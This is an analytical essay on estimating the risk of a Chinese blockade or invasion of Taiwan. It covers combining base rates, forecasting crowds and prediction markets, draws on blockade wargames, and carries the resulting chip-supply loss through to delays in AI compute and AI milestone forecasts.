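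The experiment uses questions like the one about bee stings, where researchers know the true frequency and can score answers immediately instead of waiting for hundreds of rare events. It tests whether people can express what they know as a small probability. Forecasting a blockade requires this skill, but the experiment doesn't test whether people know anything about the intentions of China's leaders, and no way of asking questions can give them that knowledge.

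Organisers can check within weeks whether a forecaster's small probabilities are consistent, whereas checking them against outcomes would take decades. The chance of "an invasion, a blockade or an attack" must be at least as high as the chance of a blockade, and a five-year risk must be at least as high as a one-year risk. Organisers can ask the same person such questions some weeks apart, first in percentages and then in odds. A forecaster whose answers contradict each other by a factor of five cannot reliably distinguish a 2% risk from a 5% risk.

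## Combining the methods and carrying the result through to AI compute

The base rates, crowd forecasts and market prices for Taiwan imply annual risks from under 1% to more than 10%. A forecaster who needs one number has to pool them and then estimate how often a crisis would cut off the supply of AI chips. The example below does both with illustrative inputs, which readers can replace with their own.

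The event here is a blockade or invasion that closes Taiwan's main island to most shipping. The first input is 1.3% a year, Laplace's estimate for a blockade of the main island. The second is 2%, the annual hazard implied by the RAND crowd's forecast of December 2025. The third is about 6%, from Polymarket's 13% for an invasion by the end of 2027. Allowing for the cost of tied-up money lowers that 13% to roughly 8%, and 8% over 17 months is 5.7% a year. The definitions don't match exactly. For example, Polymarket would count the capture of Kinmen, and the base rate covers only blockades. There is no specialist input because there is no calibrated panel to draw on.

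### Two ways to average

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the three odds together and takes the cube root:

(0.0132 × 0.0204 × 0.0638)^(1/3) = 0.0258

This converts to 2.5% a year, or 12% over five years. The simple average of the three probabilities is 3.1% a year, or 15% over five years.

The simple average is right if one of the sources is correct and the forecaster doesn't know which. For example, China may be as restrained as it has been since 1950, or it may have changed its mind and the traders have noticed. The overall risk is then the average over these possibilities. The geometric mean is better if the sources all estimate the same risk and each is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. Using it is the same as averaging log odds, which worked well in the forecasting tournaments.

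Each method has a weakness, which shows up when one input changes:

| Annual inputs | Geometric mean of odds | Simple average |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3%, 2%, 6% | 2.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.01%, 2%, 6% | 0.5% | 2.7% |
| 1.3%, 2%, 30% | 4.6% | 11.1% |
| 1.3%, 2%, 6%, 6%, 6% | 3.6% | 4.3% |

One careless forecast near zero can pull the geometric mean down, and a forecast of exactly zero, like the one RAND's crowd gave in 2024, makes it zero. The simple average can also be distorted, because one alarmist forecast can pull it up. For Taiwan the simple average seems safer, because much of the disagreement is about whether the past still predicts the future, and a planner should not let the lower forecast cancel out the higher one.

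### Sources that read each other

In the last row of the table, counting Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus as three separate sources at 6% each raises the pooled risk by more than a third, even though their forecasters see one another's numbers and read the same news. It is better to average such sources first and count the average as one source.

Some sources add no evidence because they only summarize other people's forecasts. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a policy paper on AI and national security, says many analysts see a double-digit probability of an invasion within a decade. Including that figure would count those analysts' forecasts twice.

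A worse mistake is to treat the crowd's and the market's estimates as separate evidence to add to the base rate. Moving from 1.3% to 2% multiplies the odds by 1.55, and moving from 1.3% to 6% multiplies them by 4.85. Applying both factors to the base rate gives 9.0% a year, which is higher than any of the three inputs, or 38% over five years. This would be correct only if the two groups had learned entirely different things about China.

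### Reporting a range

Taken separately, the three sources give five-year risks of 6%, 10% and 27%. Dropping each source in turn and taking the geometric mean of the other two gives 8%, 13% or 16%. An honest report of this example would therefore say "12% to 15% over five years, from sources that range from 6% to 27%", and name the sources. That range is not a confidence interval, since all three sources could be too low, as were the estimates of forecasters who thought the likely losses from a war would deter Russia from invading Ukraine.

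### What forecasters expect after a crisis begins

How a crisis affects AI depends on how the United States responds, how much chip output stops and for how long, and how quickly other countries replace it. Few forecasts cover these factors, and those forecasts are conditional.

In 2021, UnHerd consulted six superforecasters (Chivers, 2021). Their median estimate was an 83% chance that the United States would come to Taiwan's aid if China invaded, and about a 75% chance that it would try to sink the invasion ships. They gave China a 57% chance of winning a war that began before 2026 and a 66% chance of winning one that began between 2031 and 2035.

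These forecasts are more than five years old and concern an invasion. Washington's choice would be less clear-cut in a blockade. In CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), a panel discussion of its blockade wargames, Jennifer Kavanagh said it was unclear when America would get involved and with what forces, and that other countries would be hard to recruit. An analyst might therefore use 70% for a blockade instead of 83%.

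Conditional forecasts are easy to misread as statements about cause and effect. One of the superforecasters reasoned that China would not start a hopeless war, so its chance of winning had to be above 50% if it started one. On Metaculus, 19 forecasters gave an invasion a 10% chance if China disavows the use of force against Taiwan and 41% if it does not. A government willing to make that promise would probably have little desire to invade anyway, so we can't conclude that obtaining the promise would cut the risk by three quarters.

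Questions about chip output attract even fewer forecasters. In 2024, about a dozen people on Metaculus estimated the chance that, before mid-2027, attack or sabotage would cause TSMC's plants in Taiwan to lose large numbers of wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make chips. They gave a 28% chance to a loss of 10,000 wafers a month, 16% to 30,000 a month and 14% to 300,000 in a year. TSMC can process more than 16 million wafers a year, so even a loss of 300,000 would be under 2% of its capacity.

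On another Metaculus question, forecasters put the chance of wafer losses from an attack at 10% if China launches a cyberattack on Taiwan's electricity grid by 2030, and at 1.1% if it does not. The overall probability must lie between these, yet the direct forecasts were all above 10%. Unless a different threshold or date explains the gap, the forecasts contradict each other.

Only two people answered a version of the question that depended on whether China would add five American companies to its unreliable entities list. They gave 5% if it did and 4% if it did not. China added the companies, so Metaculus annulled the 4% forecast. One half of every conditional forecast is annulled this way, and for a Taiwan war it will usually be the half that assumes war, which is the one we most want to check.

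In the RAND Forecasting Initiative, 107 forecasters answered a simpler question, whether a TSMC plant in Taiwan would, before April 2024, have an emergency shutdown lasting at least 24 hours. There was no shutdown, and the crowd's last forecast, made just before the deadline, was 0%.

### What the blockade wargames found

CSIS ran 26 war games of a Chinese blockade that began in 2028. China's options ranged from coast guard boardings to attacks on American bases in Japan, and the opposing side's ranged from a cautious Taiwan acting alone to American strikes on mainland China. The designers fixed how far each side would escalate in 19 games and let the players choose in five. Each game lasted up to 20 one-week turns. CSIS used models to calculate how many merchant ships would sail for Taiwan, how many would arrive, and how much electricity the island could then generate.

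If nothing got through, Taiwan's coal ran out in week nine and electricity fell to 20% of normal, enough only for emergency services. Food was not a problem even after six months. Larger stocks and other preparations helped a great deal, keeping electricity at 80% in week eight.

In one of the middle scenarios, China attacked ships offshore while American and Taiwanese forces escorted convoys. Electricity fell to 35%, then recovered by the end of the 20 weeks. The losses were more than a hundred merchant ships, dozens of warships and hundreds of aircraft. Taiwan had much more trouble maintaining its electricity supply if China bombed the grid.

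The games tracked electricity and imports rather than chips, but chip factories need steady power. With electricity at 35%, Taiwan might keep them running by cutting off other users, but at 20% it would have to take the power from emergency services. A complete blockade would therefore probably stop chip production within about two months, or sooner if the factories ran out of chemicals.

We can't use these games to estimate how likely a blockade is, because every game starts after Xi Jinping has decided to impose one. Nor is the share of games that ended badly the probability that a blockade would end badly, because CSIS chose its scenarios to cover the possible levels of escalation, not in proportion to how likely they were. The five free games come closer to giving that probability. Some became very violent and others ended in a compromise, but five games are a very small sample, and the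 players had nothing at stake. Von Sydow likewise distinguishes forecasts, which estimate a likelihood, from scenarios.

Someone deciding how many chips to stockpile has to compare Taiwan with other risks, which requires a rough probability. Admiral Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, told the CSIS panel that analysts spend too much time on likelihoods, because everything depends on world events at the time. That may be good advice for a fleet, which has to be ready in any case, but it doesn't help someone who has to choose the size of a stockpile.

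Swift also said that quarantines had received even less study than blockades, so the crisis many experts consider most likely may have the least understood consequences.

### From a crisis to a severe loss

A severe loss here means one that removes at least 80% of the world's new AI chips for a year or more. Akimitsu gives Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production as 92%, though that figure appears to predate the Arizona plants. Most of the packaging is also done in Taiwan, so a long stoppage there would remove more than 80% of new AI chips.

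American intervention could make a severe loss more or less likely. Convoys could bring in fuel, but a wider war could destroy the grid and the factories. Without American help, Taiwan might give in quickly and leave its factories intact. Suppose the chance of a severe loss is 55% if the United States intervenes and 40% if it does not. With a 70% chance of intervention, the overall figure is

0.7 × 55% + 0.3 × 40% = 50.5%

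Raising the chance of intervention to 83% changes this by only two points. Whether America would fight is the forecast that has received the most attention, but on these assumptions it makes little difference to the supply of chips. Multiplying the 12% risk of a crisis by the chance that a crisis causes a severe loss, about 50%, gives a 6% chance of a severe loss within five years.

Other shocks need their own estimates. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that even a prolonged war in Iran would not be a huge problem for compute growth unless it escalated dramatically.

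### How far behind the world would fall

Existing chips keep running when the supply of new ones is cut. Suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and normally doubles its stock every year. If a crisis removes 80% of new supply for one year, the stock grows to 120 instead of 200.

The stock at the end of the second year depends on whether companies kept building factories in the meantime. If they did, and the second year brings the planned 200 units, the stock reaches 320, about four months behind schedule. If expansion stopped for the year, the second year brings only 100 units and the stock reaches 220, about ten months behind schedule.

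If the factories are destroyed and only 20 new units arrive each year, the stock reaches 180 after four years instead of 1,600, which puts it more than three years behind. The 180 figure is optimistic because many of the original 100 units would be wearing out by then. AI chips typically last only a few years, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

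The state of the factories is therefore crucial. In a 2023 report on how Taiwan might keep them out of Chinese hands, Yadav and Reason thought sabotage was more credible than demolition. Engineers could, for example, contaminate the mirrors in lithography machines or spoil the masks that carry the chip patterns. Taiwan could also try to evacuate the most important of TSMC's roughly 73,000 staff, though Yadav and Reason considered this unlikely. After either sabotage or evacuation, a factory might look undamaged but produce nothing for years.

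Published estimates of the recovery time differ by a factor of nine. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites one report's estimate that other firms would need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a prediction from a discussion that world processor production would fall to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says a chip factory typically takes three to five years to build. A 2025 forum simulation, *Does the Taiwan invasion prevent mankind from obtaining the aligned ASI?*, cuts American companies' supply of new compute by a factor of 12 to 18, but its code lets the remaining supply grow 3.4-fold a year, which would undo even an 18-fold cut in less than two and a half years.

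| Estimate | Year | What takes that long | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months | – | Other firms catch up with TSMC | Matching its technology does not replace its volume |
| Under 2.5 years | 2025 | Supply regrows in the simulation | Assumes very fast growth during a war |
| 3–5 years | 2026 | Building a chip factory | Assumes machines and materials are available |
| 5–7 years | 2026 | TSMC develops a process and brings new capacity to full output | Describes TSMC itself, in peacetime |
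| 15 years | 2022 | World production recovers | Assumes the loss of Taiwan's whole chip industry and its know-how |

The 15-year estimate is the oldest and predates several large investments in American chipmaking. TSMC is expanding in Arizona, and TechSpot reports that Samsung is spending about $45 billion on two factories in Texas. According to the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI*, Taiwanese companies promised to invest $250 billion in American chip and AI industries under a January 2026 trade agreement. These plants shorten the recovery only if they can operate without Taiwan. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, thought the United States was unlikely to achieve any meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

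The 20-month estimate looks too short for a war that destroyed the factories. Moving Nvidia's chips to Samsung would require new designs, new masks and months of work to reduce defects, and Samsung would still need more factories to replace TSMC's volume. Three to seven years seems more realistic. If the factories survived a blockade, recovery could take less than a year.

AI companies could reduce the effect of a shock by using existing chips differently. Training on older chips costs up to 10 or 20 times as much, according to Yadav and Reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the largest companies can sustain growth for a while by taking a bigger share of the available chips. In the forum simulation, the US government merges the AI companies, which immediately multiplies the leading company's compute by 2.5. That equals about nine months of normal growth in the simulation.

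### From lost compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) offers a way to estimate how long a loss of compute would delay AI progress. It measures progress by AI's time horizon, which is how long a human would take to do the software tasks that AI can complete with 50% reliability. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

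In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also take compute. Since both the time horizon and compute grew at steady rates over those years, the model implies that one is proportional to the other. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. During a loss that lasts D years, in which compute grows at a fraction f of its normal rate, AI then falls behind by

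delay = D × (1 − f)

In the example with destroyed factories, compute doubled 0.85 times instead of four times in four years, so f is 0.21 and the delay is 3.2 years.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which spending slows down around 2028 even without a war. In the model, this slowdown delays AI that can do a month-long task with 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years.

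The evidence for the model is limited. Whitfill and colleagues compared language models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted but levelled off somewhat for the largest ones. The model also rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve their own algorithms so quickly that they need few new chips. If such a singularity is possible, a company that already had enough compute when the crisis began might hardly slow down.

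### Mixing the risk into a timeline

Suppose a forecaster gives an AI milestone a 25% chance by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2031. A severe loss that begins soon and delays progress by three years turns the second figure into the first. With a 6% chance of such a loss, the overall chance by 2031 is

0.94 × 50% + 0.06 × 25% = 48.5%

The drop is only 1.5 points, which is an overestimate because a crisis in 2030 would come too late to cause a three-year delay by 2031. Changing the Taiwan inputs makes little difference. The result stays between 45% and 49.5% when the five-year risk of a crisis ranges from 6% to 27% and the chance that a crisis causes a severe loss ranges from 30% to 70%.

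The effect is smaller still for nearer milestones. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. With a hazard of 2.5% a year, the chance of a severe loss in the 18 months before mid-2028 is about 2%. Even if such a loss made the milestone impossible, the 50% chance of reaching it by mid-2028 would fall by only one percentage point.

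In general, the drop in the overall forecast equals the chance of a severe loss multiplied by the gap between the two conditional forecasts. With a gap of 25 points, the chance of a severe loss would have to be 40% to lower the overall forecast by ten points. The table compares the forecaster above with another who expects the milestone later, giving it a 10% chance by 2030, 40% by 2037 and 60% by 2040. The drops are calculated by assuming that half of all crises cause a severe loss and that each loss has its full effect however late it comes, so they are upper limits.

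| Annual hazard of a crisis | 50% by 2031, three-year delay | 50% by 2031, ten-year delay | 60% by 2040, three-year delay | 60% by 2040, ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 48.5% | 47.0% | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| 6% | 46.7% | 43.3% | 54.2% | 45.5% |
| 12% | 44.1% | 38.2% | 51.7% | 39.2% |

If the loss occurs, a ten-year delay reduces the first forecaster's chance by 2031 to zero. The effect becomes large when the annual risk is high and either the milestone is distant or the recovery is very long. At a hazard of 2.5%, lengthening the delay from three years to ten lowers the 2040 forecast by 4.5 points. With a three-year delay, switching from the geometric mean to the simple average raises the hazard to 3.1% but lowers the forecast by less than one point. Research on how fast chip production could recover may therefore be more useful to AI forecasters than another survey on Beijing's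 intentions.

### If AI progress changes the risk of war

The calculation so far assumes that the chance of a crisis doesn't depend on how fast AI advances. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that it may, because China's leaders might attack Taiwan to cut off its chips if they concluded that America was about to gain an insurmountable lead in AI. They would gain most by attacking before American factories could replace Taiwan's. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick still expect politics to matter most, and note that Beijing may not believe AI is close to human level.

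The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September 2026, argues that the race has changed Taiwan's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. China wanted the island long before the race began. Its regulators are considering a ban on local companies using foreign chip factories such as TSMC's, which would make little sense if Beijing planned to seize them. This is a good argument against the idea that China would invade to capture the factories, but it does not address Powers-Riggs and Bresnick's concern that China would act to deny them to America. China would lose less by doing so if it relied less on TSMC.

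Dependence on chips might also prevent a war. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) raises the possibility that ASML's lithography machines could deter one. Cutting off Taiwan also might not improve China's position in compute relative to America's. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* notes that China, too, depends on Taiwanese production for much of its compute, while America would keep TSMC's Arizona plant and whatever Intel could make.

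An example shows how much the link could matter. Suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and that without a war the milestone has a 90% chance of being reached by 2031 if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Assume also that a severe loss halves either chance.

| Chance of a severe loss if progress is fast | If progress is slow | Overall chance of the milestone by 2031 |
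|---|---|---|
| 6% | 6% | 48.5% |
| 8% | 4% | 48.1% |
| 20% | 6% | 45.4% |

Shifting the same total risk towards the fast case barely changes the forecast, which falls noticeably only if rapid progress adds a lot of new risk. Even then, a war provoked by an imminent breakthrough might start too late to prevent it, because the chips would already be in American data centres.

The same essay suggests that war might also make leaders start to take advanced AI seriously, which could lead to secret government projects and to attacks on chip factories and data centres. The projects might speed up AI progress, while the attacks would slow it down. Traders and forecasters may already consider some of these links when they estimate the chance of an invasion, so an analyst who raises their estimate further because of AI could count the same concern twice.

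### One forecast or two

The case for including war in an AI timeline is that readers assume an overall forecast covers everything. Leaving war out also biases the forecast toward earlier dates, because losing most of the world's new AI chips is much more likely to slow AI down than to speed it up.

The case for keeping war separate is that the Taiwan estimate is so uncertain. Readers who see only 48.5% cannot tell whether the forecaster considered Taiwan, and they cannot replace the 6% with their own number. They also lose the two forecasts they most need for planning, one for a world with chips and one for a world without them. An AI company choosing where to build data centres would prepare differently for those two worlds, and neither matches the average. To be consistent, a forecaster who includes Taiwan should presumably also include a Korean war, a financial crash and strict regulation,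 each with its own doubtful probability.

The forecaster can meet both concerns by publishing all four numbers: 50% without a severe loss, 25% with one, a 6% chance of the loss, and 48.5% overall. A reader who thinks the chance of a severe loss is 20% can then work out an overall forecast of 45%. Scoring is also fairer, because if no severe loss occurs by 2031, scorers can judge the 50% on its own, without crediting or blaming the forecaster for a guess about what Beijing would do.
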